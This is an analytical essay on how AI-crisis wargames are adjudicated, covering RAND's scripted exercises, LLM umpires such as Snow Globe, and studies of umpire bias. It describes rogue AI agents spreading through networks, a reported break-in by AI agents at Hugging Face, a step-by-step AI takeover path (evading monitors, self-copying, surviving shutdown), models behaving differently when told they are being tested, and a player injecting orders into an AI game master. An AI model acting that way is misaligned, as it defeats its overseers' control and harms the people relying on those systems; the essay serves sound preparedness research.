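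The 1995 exercise also shows how an idea can pass from the designers to the participants and back. The exercise materials introduced a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a protected core of the networks that the country can't function without. One team thought it neither feasible nor affordable, and another thought the Defense Department should run it. Molander and colleagues sum up the consensus by quoting a participant, "We don't know what it is, but we must have it." They then recommended a feasibility study. If the game had made the players run the country on this core network for a turn, somebody would have had to decide which systems belonged to it.

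### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants included 17 current or former US officials, 11 of them in the fourth run. Most of the others were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Nine of the 12 participants in the third run were junior analysts.

In turn one, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. It has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. By turn two, a week later, the government has confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their goals are unknown.

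Participants mainly wanted to know who had carried out the attack. If China had, they considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly to head off Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had, the United States might need a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They pointed out that the government could hardly threaten China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so they also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

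They also asked whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. They wanted to know which machines and infrastructure were most vulnerable, whether the government could shut these down without shutting down everything else, and how much that would harm the economy. In turn two they tried to work out the AI's motives, partly so they could communicate with it.

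Smith and colleagues report how many of the four groups raised many of these points:

| What participants raised | Runs |
|---|---|
| Who carried out the attack | 4 |
| Whether more attacks would follow | 4 |
| Shutting down selected machines and infrastructure | 4 |
| Ways to attack the rogue AI | 4 |
| Cooperation with China against the AI | 4 |
| Backups for essential services | 4 |
| How the public would react | 2 |
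| Communications that the AI hadn't compromised | 1 |

The last row shows what a ruling could have added. In turn two of every run, participants recommended plans that relied on large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Only one group pointed out that AI agents spreading through the world's networks had probably compromised the telephone system. A group can finish a scripted exercise without noticing this gap in its plan, whereas an umpire could have told the other three groups that their calls weren't getting through or that the AI was listening to them.

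Guessing wrong about China also had no consequences. Suppose one group blames China in turn one and recommends sending the fleet towards Taiwan, while another suspects an AI and recommends calling Beijing. A week later both learn that an AI did it, and both decide to ask China for help. In a game with consequences, the first group might find that Chinese ships had also put to sea and that nobody in Beijing would answer. The participants identified this danger themselves, and it is probably their most important insight, but the format can't show how much damage the wrong guess would do or whether a government could repair it.

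### What they asked for

Many participants thought the government's current capabilities were inadequate. They wanted it to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, trace its origin or owner, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Because most AI experts work for private companies, some suggested a standing arrangement with AI developers. Participants also asked for ways to deter other countries from exploiting the crisis, and for a private channel to China, set up in advance, for dealing with a rogue AI. Their ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics.

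They also wanted plans, which RAND calls playbooks, for selective shutdowns, international cooperation, developing AI defences while under attack, and using force against an AI. Two groups wanted a plan for talking to the public but couldn't agree on what to tell people. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the government needed to end the crisis.

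Participants were probably right about many of the gaps. Someone who has spent years in a department knows whether it has a plan for disconnecting the water supply from the internet, and other people can check. It is harder to say whether a proposed capability would work. In backcasting, some participants suggested that shutdown switches might have to be physically built into machines, since the AI could have compromised the software. That may be sensible, but nothing in the exercise could show whether the switches would work or how many manufacturers would agree to install them.

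The list contains seven main capabilities and five playbooks. Participants also had no budget that forced them to choose between these requests, so the list is weaker evidence of their priorities than the limited actions in Intelligence Rising were.

### From notes to findings

RAND designed the exercises to answer three questions: which issues participants were trying to understand, which capabilities they wanted, and which playbooks the government should write. In each run, a dedicated notetaker recorded what participants said on these points and any needs they only implied. RAND analysts who had watched the exercises then reviewed the notes from all four runs and picked out the issues that participants' decisions had depended on.

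This process leaves a better record than most free-form AI games do. It includes notes made at the time, while the Intelligence Rising study relied on facilitators' memories for most of its games. Readers can also see that some points came up in all four groups and others in only one. But the analysts had to decide when a discussion implied a need, so another team might have produced a somewhat different list. Smith and colleagues don't report having two people sort the same notes independently.

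Some of the findings also follow closely from the scenario. The designers withheld the attacker's identity, and participants asked for better ways to identify attackers. In the summary of turn one, the government is already considering a shutdown of digital systems, and every group discussed shutdowns. Many participants thought the rogue AI had spread so far that an effective response might be almost impossible. But the designers decided how far it had spread, so this pessimism is not evidence about how a real escape would go. The script had less influence on participants' reasoning about China, because it left them to decide what each possible attacker would mean for relations with Beijing.

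### A moonshot, a virus and a national champion

The format works better in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), because the main result is a disagreement between participants. RAND ran this scenario six times. In turn one, US intelligence reports that China's leaders have started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In turn two, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support.

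Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to act faster, even if that meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

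Since everyone in a run heard the same briefing, these differences must have come largely from participants' beliefs and the discussion. In a free-form game, one group might favour a deal because its umpire had made China friendlier. The finding can also help a government choose which questions to study before a crisis, such as whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. It doesn't show which side was right. Nobody played China, so nobody could turn down the deal. In the AI Futures Project's "Optimal China" game, by contrast, the players tried to negotiate a pause and failed.

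RAND has used another scenario more often. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants debated whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. That is reasonable, but it is also what one would expect from people who have just been told that a new virus has spread around the world. They might have put intelligence work first if the police in the scenario had caught those responsible before the virus was released.

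In 2026 RAND Europe used the method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a Cabinet. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, an advanced AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The Cabinet has to decide whether to act against the model's developer, which the government has funded and publicly promoted as a national asset. The Cabinet also has to rely on the company's account of the risks, because it cannot reliably test the model itself.

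In turn two, a competing model appears with FlowGPT's capabilities and few safety restrictions. Its weights are open, so anyone can download and run it. Pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem, however well the Cabinet applied it in turn one. The designers can therefore make every group confront open-weight models, even one that would otherwise have spent the whole session on FlowGPT. But the competitor would have appeared even if a Cabinet had used turn one to negotiate limits on such releases with its allies.

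In Europe, the officials had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis, so they argued over whether the attacks amounted to one when they could have been planning a response. This result depends less on the officials' opinions than the others do, because the researchers could observe the argument directly and no umpire had to make a ruling. The officials proposed agreeing on thresholds beforehand, which would be easy to test by giving thresholds to some groups but not others and comparing how quickly they reached a decision.

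Other organisations use similar scenarios, but don't always explain how they decide what happens. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, held a simulation at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. According to the institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants played US agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors such as China. The scenario began with unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference and then the possibility that China had discovered AGI. The institute's account doesn't explain whether the organisers wrote these developments in advance or changed them in response to the teams. One attendee concluded that the government has no plan for such events. The simulation couldn't establish that, though people who know the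 government's plans could check it.

### Why RAND accepts the script

Smith and colleagues think the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly through laws passed in advance, and expect policy to develop through crises instead. They therefore want to use the exercises to find out what the government would need in a crisis while there is still time to prepare. Because nobody knows which kind of experience will matter, they want to hear from many different people, and a two-hour exercise without preparation is easier to repeat with new groups. The last round of the social scientists' Cold War game took as many working hours as dozens of Day After exercises with a dozen people each.

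The argument from 1993 also still applies. If the four Robot Insurgency groups had been able to change the course of the crisis, one might have spent turn two in a naval confrontation and another in talks with Beijing, and RAND could not have compared their views on fighting a rogue AI. An umpire would also have had to invent most of the AI's actions, which would have varied from run to run. The script contains just as much invention, but every group faces the same script and critics can examine it. RAND published the materials for its nuclear exercises so that teachers could run them.

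These reasons justify using the exercises to collect questions, disagreements and gaps in preparation. That use fits Girven's description of the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". But a government is better prepared only if its plans work, and participants never see whether the plans they recommend would fail. They also can't show that the designers were wrong about the crisis. A group might have contained the AI by cutting off the right data centres in turn one, but turn two still opens with the agents all over the world.

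In a 1973 paper on scenario design at RAND, summarised on the blog that published *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game*, Peter deLeon distinguished two ways to run a crisis game. The scenario can force players to act, or the control team can let them start a crisis themselves and prod them if they're too cautious. He thought the first approach suited less experienced players, such as students, while professionals knew enough to drive the game themselves. RAND's Day After AGI exercises use the first approach with former deputy secretaries, who could probably handle more freedom but would have little time to use it in two hours.

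RAND could also keep the written scenario while letting players' choices have some consequences. The designers might write two versions of turn two, one for groups that threatened China in turn one and one for groups that didn't. RAND could still compare discussions among groups that received the same version, although it would need more runs to have enough groups for each. A difference between the two sets of groups wouldn't show that the threat had caused it, because the groups' own earlier choices would have determined which version they received.

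RAND has proposed different changes for future runs of Robot Insurgency. Participants may be able to identify the attacker quickly, may face a version in which the country has already protected its infrastructure, or may receive finished playbooks to criticise. Comparing these runs with the first four would come closer to an experiment that varies one feature, and might show whether knowing the attacker early changes what participants recommend. It would not show how much the protection helps, because the designers would decide how many power stations stay on.

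## Language models as umpires

RAND wrote its AI crises in advance partly because an umpire would have produced a different crisis in every run. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gives players freedom because it can rule on any move they can put into words. Software can save each ruling and ask the model for it again, but free-form rulings often change on the second try, so using a model does not ensure reproducibility. A plausible-sounding argument can also mislead the model.

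### How Snow Globe rules on a move

In 2024 Hogan and Brennen released Snow Globe, free software for games in which players describe their moves in their own words. They built it at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies.

The software keeps a "history", an ordered list of everything that has happened and who wrote each entry. If the game involves secrets, each player can have a separate, incomplete history. In one example, the invented countries of Azuristan and Crimsonia both want Tyriana, a province of Azuristan that has just declared independence. The software sends the model the history, a short description of Azuristan's president, and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" The model writes the president's plan, then writes one for Crimsonia's premier without seeing the president's.

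Next the model acts as umpire. It receives both plans, with instructions to "weave these plans into a cohesive narrative" of the next month and to include "unexpected consequences." The software adds the resulting narrative to the history as the ruling, and the next turn starts from there.

In the published example, both leaders want to avoid war, and both carry out more or less what they planned. But several of Tyriana's leaders defect to Azuristan, and foreign governments threaten sanctions. No player planned the defections, which came from the three-word instruction. That instruction serves the same purpose as the separate committee that introduced unplanned events in RAND's 1950s game.

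This is free adjudication, with no table, odds or die. The instruction also favours the players, because little in the task of combining two plans into one story would lead a model to rule that either plan fails. Hogan and Brennen report that the model commonly repeats itself from turn to turn and invents plans the players never made. Invented plans could ruin a policy game, since a government team might read that it had signed a treaty it never proposed.

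People can take over any of these jobs. A web page shows a human player the text the model would have received, and a human umpire can use the same page. A person can also lead a team of AI advisers, write the scenario or analyse the finished game.

Hogan and Brennen ran a single one-year turn 20 times for each of three pairs of leaders. Armed conflict broke out once when both leaders were "doves", 4 times when only Crimsonia's was a "hawk", and 14 times when both were hawks. The difference between 1 and 4 could easily be chance, but the rise to 14 could not. Hogan and Brennen conclude that repeated runs can show how leaders' personalities affect outcomes. However, the model wrote both the plans and the ruling, so the 14 wars depend partly on how readily it rules that a threat leads to war. Having a person or a different model rule on the saved plans would help separate the effect of the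 plans from the effect of the ruling.

### AI incidents and intelligence officers

In the same 2024 paper, Hogan and Brennen automated HAIWIRE, a game about AI incidents with randomly drawn incidents and developments, but the model didn't umpire it. In their example, a company's chess robot has broken a seven-year-old opponent's finger. The model, playing the whole management team, promised an apology, an investigation and, if necessary, a recall. It then drew a card about employees who were angry that nobody had told them what was going on. People had written that card beforehand, so the model's promises couldn't affect it. The game took less than a minute, using a model small enough to run on a gaming laptop and far weaker than those of 2026.

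In-Q-Tel later used Snow Globe with the CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary test and then a game in April 2025, in which six people worked out a response to a geopolitical crisis with help from AI assistants. Participants gave the experience an average rating of 4.25 out of 5, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested something they hadn't considered. Probably only four people answered, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number. These results are about AI advisers and provide little evidence about AI umpires.

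In testing, Mistral 7B, a small model, often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when this didn't fit the character it was playing. An umpire with the same tendency would repeatedly end crises too peacefully. In-Q-Tel has also connected Snow Globe to a dataset of 496 historical crises. Researchers could use it to compare a model's rulings with what happened, although the model's training data may include how those crises ended.

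Brennan and colleagues describe a language model's ability to invent unplanned events as "hallucination with purpose". This is useful when a game needs an unexpected defection, but the same ability also leads the model to invent treaties that no team proposed.

### Instructors and a model at the Army War College

At the US Army War College, a language model helps instructors make rulings, but the instructors have the final say. In September 2025, Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield described the college's Pacific Strategy exercise in its online journal, War Room. Over three days, student teams play out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Each turn ends with a briefing, a map and a written plan, usually 5 to 10 pages long.

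The instructors discuss the main results, then give the model both plans, the scenario book and course material. They ask it where the plans conflict and what outcome it recommends. In the first trial they gave it no criteria, so it used its own: how each team balanced risk against decisiveness, combined different kinds of forces, and worked with allies. These criteria roughly match the curriculum, which suits a course, but the model may have favored plans that resembled the teaching material rather than plans that were likely to work.

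When a large battle breaks out, the instructors decide the result and the language model estimates the losses. After one invasion, it estimated that China had lost about 70 per cent of two brigades in a failed landing in the south. A student could easily mistake this for the output of a combat model. The language model had a list of each side's units, but Spahr and his co-authors mention no combat tables that the percentage could have come from.

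The instructors corrected invented facts and sometimes changed an outcome so that students had to deal with a particular problem, such as recovering a disabled ship. This resembles semi-rigid adjudication, except that the proposed result comes from a model's judgement rather than a table.

The college's earlier games on the subject had strict rules and slow adjudication, and their results were mixed. In the new exercise, teams heard the main results immediately and received a detailed report 30 to 60 minutes later. The instructors considered it a success. But they had dropped the strict rules and added the model at the same time, so free adjudication alone might explain much of the improvement. They report no test comparing the model's recommendations with rulings instructors made without it.

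The government's AI system kept freezing, so instructors switched to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, often on personal subscriptions. The college wants a game that works for 400 students in 24 seminars. If the seminars use different models, the same plan could succeed in one seminar and fail in another. War Room recommends agreed figures for recurring questions, such as how far an aircraft carrier can travel in 72 hours, which would bring back a small part of the old rulebook.

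### NATO tests a model on written rules

The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports on Frontlines of Rasputitsa, an experiment in using a model to apply wargame rules that the centre held in Norway on 28 November 2025. In the first phase, AI played a complete wargame by itself and produced a coherent story but made critical errors in procedure. In the second, people played with the AI's help, and it explained the rules well but applied them inaccurately. In the third, the centre gave it the rules in a structured format, and it followed them much better and gave clearer rulings.

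The centre published no figures, and the people involved may have improved with practice between the second and third phases. Still, the second phase is a useful warning that a model may not follow a rule even if it explains the rule well. *NATO Wants More AI to Streamline Training, Simulation* (Magnuson, 2026) reports that NATO has since used AI on a small scale to help organise a major exercise, but that is a different job from umpiring.

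### A software game master for the AI race

Small public games already leave all adjudication to a language model. In Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim*, set in a world based on the *AI 2027* scenario, five teams play the United States, China, two AI companies, and a coalition of Europe and its allies. In each of six rounds, each team secretly submits one to three actions in its own words. An AI game master rules on all the actions together, up to 15 per round, writes the next situation, and updates four scores for each team. These scores decide who wins.

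Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a team may win because of a ruling that would have gone the other way on a second try. Players can't see this luck as they could with a die, and Contrary Research tells them that the game has no dice and no luck.

Letting players type whatever they like also means that a player could disguise an instruction to the game master as a move, for example by slipping in an order to give one team full marks. *CriticaLLM* (2026), a design for fantasy role-playing games, guards against this by using one model to tell the story and another to check what players have typed.

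### The same move, ruled on twice

CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that AI can make wargames cheaper and easier to replicate. Analytical games for the US government typically cost hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and their reports often leave out the methods. With a model, analysts can record every prompt and run several games for the price of one. But the paper mostly discusses AI players and AI-written scenarios, and it includes no measurements of AI umpires.

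Epstein measured them by replaying logged actions with the same die rolls. In one example, a player claims a 60 per cent chance of success and the die shows 10. The rulebook sets a target of 9 and adds 2 to the roll for the player's arguments, so the action succeeds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, sets a target of 12 and adds nothing, so the action fails.

The models' rulings also varied between runs, especially under free adjudication. Claude Opus 5 changed 15.9 per cent of outcomes on a second run under free adjudication, compared with 2.9 per cent under semi-rigid adjudication. If changes are independent, Opus would repeat all 42 outcomes in a game 29 per cent of the time under semi-rigid adjudication, and less than once in 1,000 tries under free adjudication. In a live game, a single changed outcome could lead the players to make different decisions.

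Switching models changed more outcomes than rerunning the same model, by about 3 percentage points, but nine games are too few to confirm the difference. Epstein left the models' settings at their defaults and didn't record exact versions, so it may be impossible to repeat the study precisely. Companies also update and withdraw models, so a game that relies on a particular one may become impossible to rerun within a few years, whereas the Prussian tables of 1862 still give the same odds as they did then.

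These differences are easy to miss if an organiser checks only the success rate. A panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful actions rose by only 8 because most of the changes cancelled out. The panel's members never answered "not sure" in 1,511 rulings, although they had that option. Rulings on which they disagreed widely were no more likely to differ from the rulebook's than those on which they nearly agreed.

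Consistency can also come from repeating a questionable rule. Epstein's rulebook starts from the player's estimate and adjusts it for the number of arguments for and against. Players claimed an average 58.5 per cent chance of success, which the rulebook raised to 74.3 per cent. Under semi-rigid adjudication, Gemini kept the rulebook's target in 93 per cent of rulings, so its rulings largely reflected the players' optimism. Nobody knows whether 74.3 per cent is too high, because no human umpires have ruled on the same actions.

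Agreement between models doesn't settle such questions either. In a separate test on Australian medical policy, Epstein found that eight AI systems gave the same wrong answer. An AI auditor then accepted their answer, even though the original policy document contradicted it.

### Good arguments and bad rulings

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, come closest to comparing AI umpires with human ones. They gave 22 models actions from a horror role-playing game and asked whether the player had to roll dice or could succeed automatically. Experienced human game masters had checked the right answers. The models got an average of 8 per cent of the 5,376 cases wrong, but much depended on how the player described the action:

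| How the player describes the action | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| Plainly | 3.6% |
| Leaving out or playing down the risk | 6.8% |
| Claiming to be an expert | 9.6% |
| Giving a plausible but irrelevant reason | 17.1% |

For example, a player might say that a wall has rough bricks and is therefore easy to climb. GPT-5.4 got 8 per cent of the plain descriptions wrong and 43 per cent of those that included an irrelevant reason. The best models did far better (Claude Sonnet 5 got 3 per cent wrong overall), but newer versions weren't always an improvement.

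Nearly all the errors favoured the player. Models let 9.3 per cent of risky actions succeed without a roll but required an unnecessary roll for only 0.1 per cent of routine ones. The routine actions were designed to be free of risk, so they were probably easier to judge. Even so, an organiser can't remove a consistent bias by asking the model again and averaging its answers.

Persuasive players have a similar advantage in matrix games. Chen and colleagues left persuasion and intimidation out of their test because human game masters often disagree about them. Much of diplomacy consists of persuasion and intimidation, so a policy game may be harder for a model than this test was.

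AI judges show similar weaknesses outside games. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports on twelve tests of bias, such as whether an answer's position affects the verdict. Averaged over the tests, the median 2026 model changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain, slightly more than the 8.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024.

A log of the model's reasons may not reveal a bias in its rulings. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers labelled one of two texts new and the other old, then swapped the labels. On one set of texts, the swap shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 per cent in favour of whichever text was labelled new. The paper's title calls this kind of bias "unacknowledged". Rerunning the move with a different label would be a better check than reading the stated reasons.

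### An AI ruling on a story about AI

In a game about loss of control, an AI umpire may have to decide whether a system much like itself could escape or deceive its operators. Little direct evidence exists on whether this similarity biases its rulings.

Epstein's exercise offers a small test of whether language models favour AI agents when they umpire, because it is about an AI incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In one of the exercise's actions, the next generation of agents takes up its predecessors' work. This succeeded in 6 of 9 games under the rulebook. It succeeded more often in four of the six sets of AI rulings, and the panel of four models allowed it in all nine games. But when Epstein reran four of the sets, it succeeded in 6 or 7 games every time, which is too close to the rulebook's 6 to show that the models favoured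 the agents.

Models may also favour their own writing, as they did in earlier research that Epstein cites. In an automated Snow Globe game, the same model may write both the plans and the ruling. However, Chen and colleagues found no clear sign that models were easier on arguments from their own developer's models. *The Silent Judge* found a preference for texts labelled as human over those labelled as AI-written. If model umpires share this preference, the team playing the AI could get worse odds than a human team with the same argument.

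The subject might also affect a model's judgement. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average rating from 21 to 7. Without the sentence, 17 models gave the most weight to the chance of success, but with it, 12 gave the most weight to civilian casualties.

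Chupilkin tested models as decision-makers, whereas an umpire has to say what would happen. But a scenario about a misaligned AI may look like a test of alignment even without such a sentence, and that could make a model less willing to rule that the AI's plan works.

Organisers could test for this by replaying the same moves with human hackers in place of the rogue AI, keeping abilities and access the same. If the odds change, the umpire is responding to the label. The same test would work on human umpires, whose opinions about AI could also affect the odds they give.

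## Ruling on events that have no precedent

Nobody has watched an AI spread through the world's networks while governments tried to stop it, so an umpire in an AI crisis game lacks the experience that let Prussian umpires of the 1870s rule without tables. Anyone who writes a table for such a game lacks it too. Replaying a move with human hackers in place of a rogue AI can show that an umpire rules inconsistently, but it can't show which ruling is right.

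The fullest account of how ruling without precedent affects a game is *The Diabolus in Machina of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2013). Stephen Downes-Martin, a research professor at the Naval War College, argues that the usual methods of adjudication become unreliable when the problem is new. In his view, organisers assume that umpires are impartial when the umpires are really the dominant players. He also thinks organisers are wrong to treat the other players' decisions as the game's main product.

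### The umpire as the dominant player

Downes-Martin's argument is about "discovery" games, which are run to learn something unknown about a new problem. He begins with a small battle, a case where adjudication works. The umpire can work out the possible outcomes from physics and a long record of similar fights. The umpire then rolls dice to pick one, or chooses the one that gives players the problem the sponsor wants to study, and decides what to tell each team.

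In a new kind of crisis, the umpire also has to guess what could happen. Downes-Martin's example is an information war during a regional nuclear conflict. Nobody has fought one, so the umpire has no statistics to consult. Organisers usually supply expert advisers, but they are extrapolating too, and Downes-Martin asks why they aren't playing if they understand the problem better than the players. An umpire who wants to steer players towards a useful problem must also forecast how they will react, which is what the game was supposed to reveal. He made an earlier version of this argument in his 2011 speaker's notes, where he wrote that umpires "decide the rules of the game dynamically from a position of ignorance".

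An umpire can decide a great deal without seeming to, as happened in one of the few Cold War games that ended in nuclear use. Pauly described the game at the forum that Burns and colleagues recorded. The Soviet team had planned a pre-emptive strike as a contingency, and the strike went ahead without the players getting the chance to order it. They said later that with more time to discuss it they might not have used the weapons. Someone at the forum suggested that the control team should have asked the players first, because it is "much easier to draft a contingent order than to actually give the order".

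Downes-Martin also expects umpires to be overconfident. He cites research in which the least competent quarter of people placed themselves in the second-highest quarter, and other work in which older, more experienced people overestimated their control over events that involve chance. He concludes that games about new problems fill up with people who wrongly believe they are experts.

This goes further than the research supports, because the first finding comes from tests of skills such as logic and grammar, which are very different from umpiring. A new crisis also has familiar parts. When a government orders a data centre to shut down, a lawyer knows how companies respond to emergency orders, and an engineer knows how long it takes to cut the power. Neither knows whether the AI has already copied itself elsewhere. An organiser can ask each expert only about the part they know and mark rulings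 on the rest as guesses.

Pellegrino's remark that naval officers have practised only in peacetime supports Downes-Martin's argument and extends the problem to subjects that look well understood, such as naval battles. Pellegrino told the forum that if you concentrate on the rulings instead of the players' decisions, you've "got your eye on the wrong ball", but Downes-Martin doesn't think the decisions are safe to rely on either.

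### Do players' decisions predict anything?

His reason is that people are poor at predicting what they would do with different information and confidently give wrong explanations for their own decisions. A player who orders a shutdown in a game knows it is a game and has only the information the umpire chose to give, so the order is weak evidence of what an official would do in a real crisis.

Downes-Martin still thinks that the situations players create can be valuable. Before the battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese navy's wargames raised the possibility that an American carrier force would appear on the flank of the Japanese fleet. Senior officers dismissed the idea, but American carriers did appear there. He argues that the move in the game raised a possibility that deserved attention, even though it wasn't a prediction, and that the officers who dismissed it were too senior for anyone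 to challenge.

The best evidence against his view of players' decisions is Green's *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004), which compared ways of forecasting the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Students who acted out the conflicts with each other produced 105 forecasts, of which 62 per cent were correct. Students who used only their judgement were right 32 per cent of the time, and 23 game theorists were right 31 per cent of the time. Decisions in a role-play can therefore help predict real ones, even when the players have little in common with the people they represent.

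But the role-players only had to work out how people would respond to each other, and nobody had to rule on whether an untested technology would work. Green's result therefore supports using a game to study whether a president and a chief executive would reach a deal, but it doesn't support a forecast that also depends on an umpire's ruling about what the AI did next. Even without such rulings, the role-plays were wrong 38 per cent of the time.

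### Studying the umpires too

Downes-Martin proposes that analysts study umpires as they do the other players, and that they focus on beliefs instead of decisions. After each move, every team, including the umpires, says what it thinks the others are trying to achieve, what message they are sending and what they believe about it. It also states what message its own action should send. Analysts then compare the intended messages with the ones the other teams received. He expects this to work because people keep their beliefs even when the evidence contradicts them, so a belief that appears in a game will probably persist in a real crisis.

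The Naval War College and US Strategic Command used part of this design in a 2009 game about deterrence. They collected the playing teams' messages and beliefs but didn't analyse the umpires as players, so the more original half of the proposal remained untested. Will Startin, who designs games for the Navy Warfare Development Command, told the 2022 forum that his team does count the umpires as a player and checks their rulings. A lead umpire reviews whether each ruling was fair and whether the team can explain it. His umpires have two weeks for each move, which leaves much more time for review than the AI games do.

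If people misreport why they act, they may also misreport what they believe, a difficulty with the proposal that Downes-Martin partly recognised. In his 2011 notes, he warns against using such statements directly, so an analyst has to infer beliefs from what people do. This gives the analyst some of the power that the proposal was meant to expose in the umpire.

Beliefs about a very new subject may also be less stable than he assumes, as they seem to have been in RAND's 1995 exercises on cyberattacks. An official thinking about rogue AI for the first time may change their mind within hours, and again within a year.

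Studying the umpires is still worthwhile and can take little effort. Before play, each umpire could write down how likely they think the AI is to escape in a crisis like the one in the scenario. If an umpire expects an escape in eight crises out of ten, then runs ten games and rules that the AI escapes in eight, the results probably reflect little more than the umpire's opinion.

### When nobody knows what the AI can do

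If Sepinsky is right that the largest error in a wargame comes from people's inability to predict their own decisions, a somewhat wrong ruling on the outcome matters less. But he was comparing players' decisions with the results of physical attacks, which umpires can model better than any other part of a war.

In an AI crisis, uncertainty about what the AI can do can matter more than uncertainty about what people will do. In an invented example, informed people put the chance that a company obeys a shutdown order somewhere between 60 and 90 per cent, but the chance that the AI is still confined to the site anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent, because they disagree about its capabilities. At the midpoints, the chance of a clean shutdown is 0.75 × 0.5, or about 38 per cent. Varying only the company estimate gives results from 30 to 45 per cent, while varying only the AI estimate gives results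 from about 8 to 68 per cent.

With these numbers, even a perfect forecast of the company's behaviour would remove little of the uncertainty. Sepinsky's claim would hold again if tests had narrowed the range for the AI to, say, 45 to 55 per cent. It also holds for questions that don't depend much on the AI's abilities, such as which department takes charge.

The two kinds of error are also hard to separate in an AI crisis. If the AI can fake the site's status reports, officials will act on false information, so a mistake about its abilities becomes a mistake about their behaviour. The AI also makes its own decisions. League and Dawson point out that researchers can predict a model's behaviour in a new situation, like a person's, only from its behaviour in similar ones, which is little help with a system that nobody has built yet.

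However, umpires now have at least one case, the break-in at Hugging Face, on which to base rulings about how AI agents get into an outside company. The case is much less useful for judging whether a more capable AI could hold out for weeks against several governments.

### Where each method puts the guess

Every method of adjudication must produce an answer to whether the AI escaped. When nobody knows, that answer is a guess, and the method determines only who makes it, when, and how much of it other people can see.

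| Method | Where the guess is | What an outsider can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | In a number the designer chose before play | The number, and how the results change with a different one |
| Free | In the umpire's judgement | The umpire's reasons, if anyone recorded them |
| Semi-rigid | In the table and in the umpire's changes to it | Both, including which team the changes favoured |
| Matrix game | In the odds that the group or umpire sets | The arguments, and the spread of estimates if people gave them separately |
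| Scripted turn | In the text the organisers wrote | The text, but not what the players' own plans would have led to |

A table makes the guess behind a ruling easiest to see, but a printed number can also look better founded than it is. Players may accept that an AI escapes one time in three because the figure is in the rulebook. A script is easy to read, but participants have trouble recognising it as a guess because they receive it as news.

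A language model that umpires freely also makes this guess, based on its training, and nobody can look up the figure it used. It may also repeat a familiar story instead of reasoning about the situation. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran with language models, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. An AI umpire trained on many stories about AI takeovers could repeat them in the same way.

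Rolling dice doesn't remove an umpire's guesswork when an event has no precedent. Turnitsa explains that designers add randomness because no model can account for every variable in a real operation. This works well when the odds are known, as with a gun that hits a quarter of the time. But if an umpire says "50 per cent" because nobody has any idea, the roll produces an outcome from a guessed probability.

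### Five likely steps and one unlikely path

Small uncertainties compound when a story needs several rulings. Suppose an AI takes over in a game by evading its monitors, copying itself, earning money, winning over an official and surviving a shutdown. The umpire considers each step likely and gives it a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones succeeded. The whole path then has a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵), or 8 per cent if the umpire gives each step 60 per cent.

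An umpire who doesn't roll dice and always picks the more likely result will produce this takeover every time. Players will have watched five reasonable rulings in a row, so the ending will feel much more probable than 17 per cent. That figure is the chance of this particular route to a takeover, and the AI could fail to win over an official but succeed in some other way.

The calculation also shows how a slight bias builds up over several steps. If one umpire gives every step 80 per cent and another gives every step 60, they would hardly seem to disagree when discussing any single step, but the first would put the whole path at 33 per cent, about four times the second's estimate.

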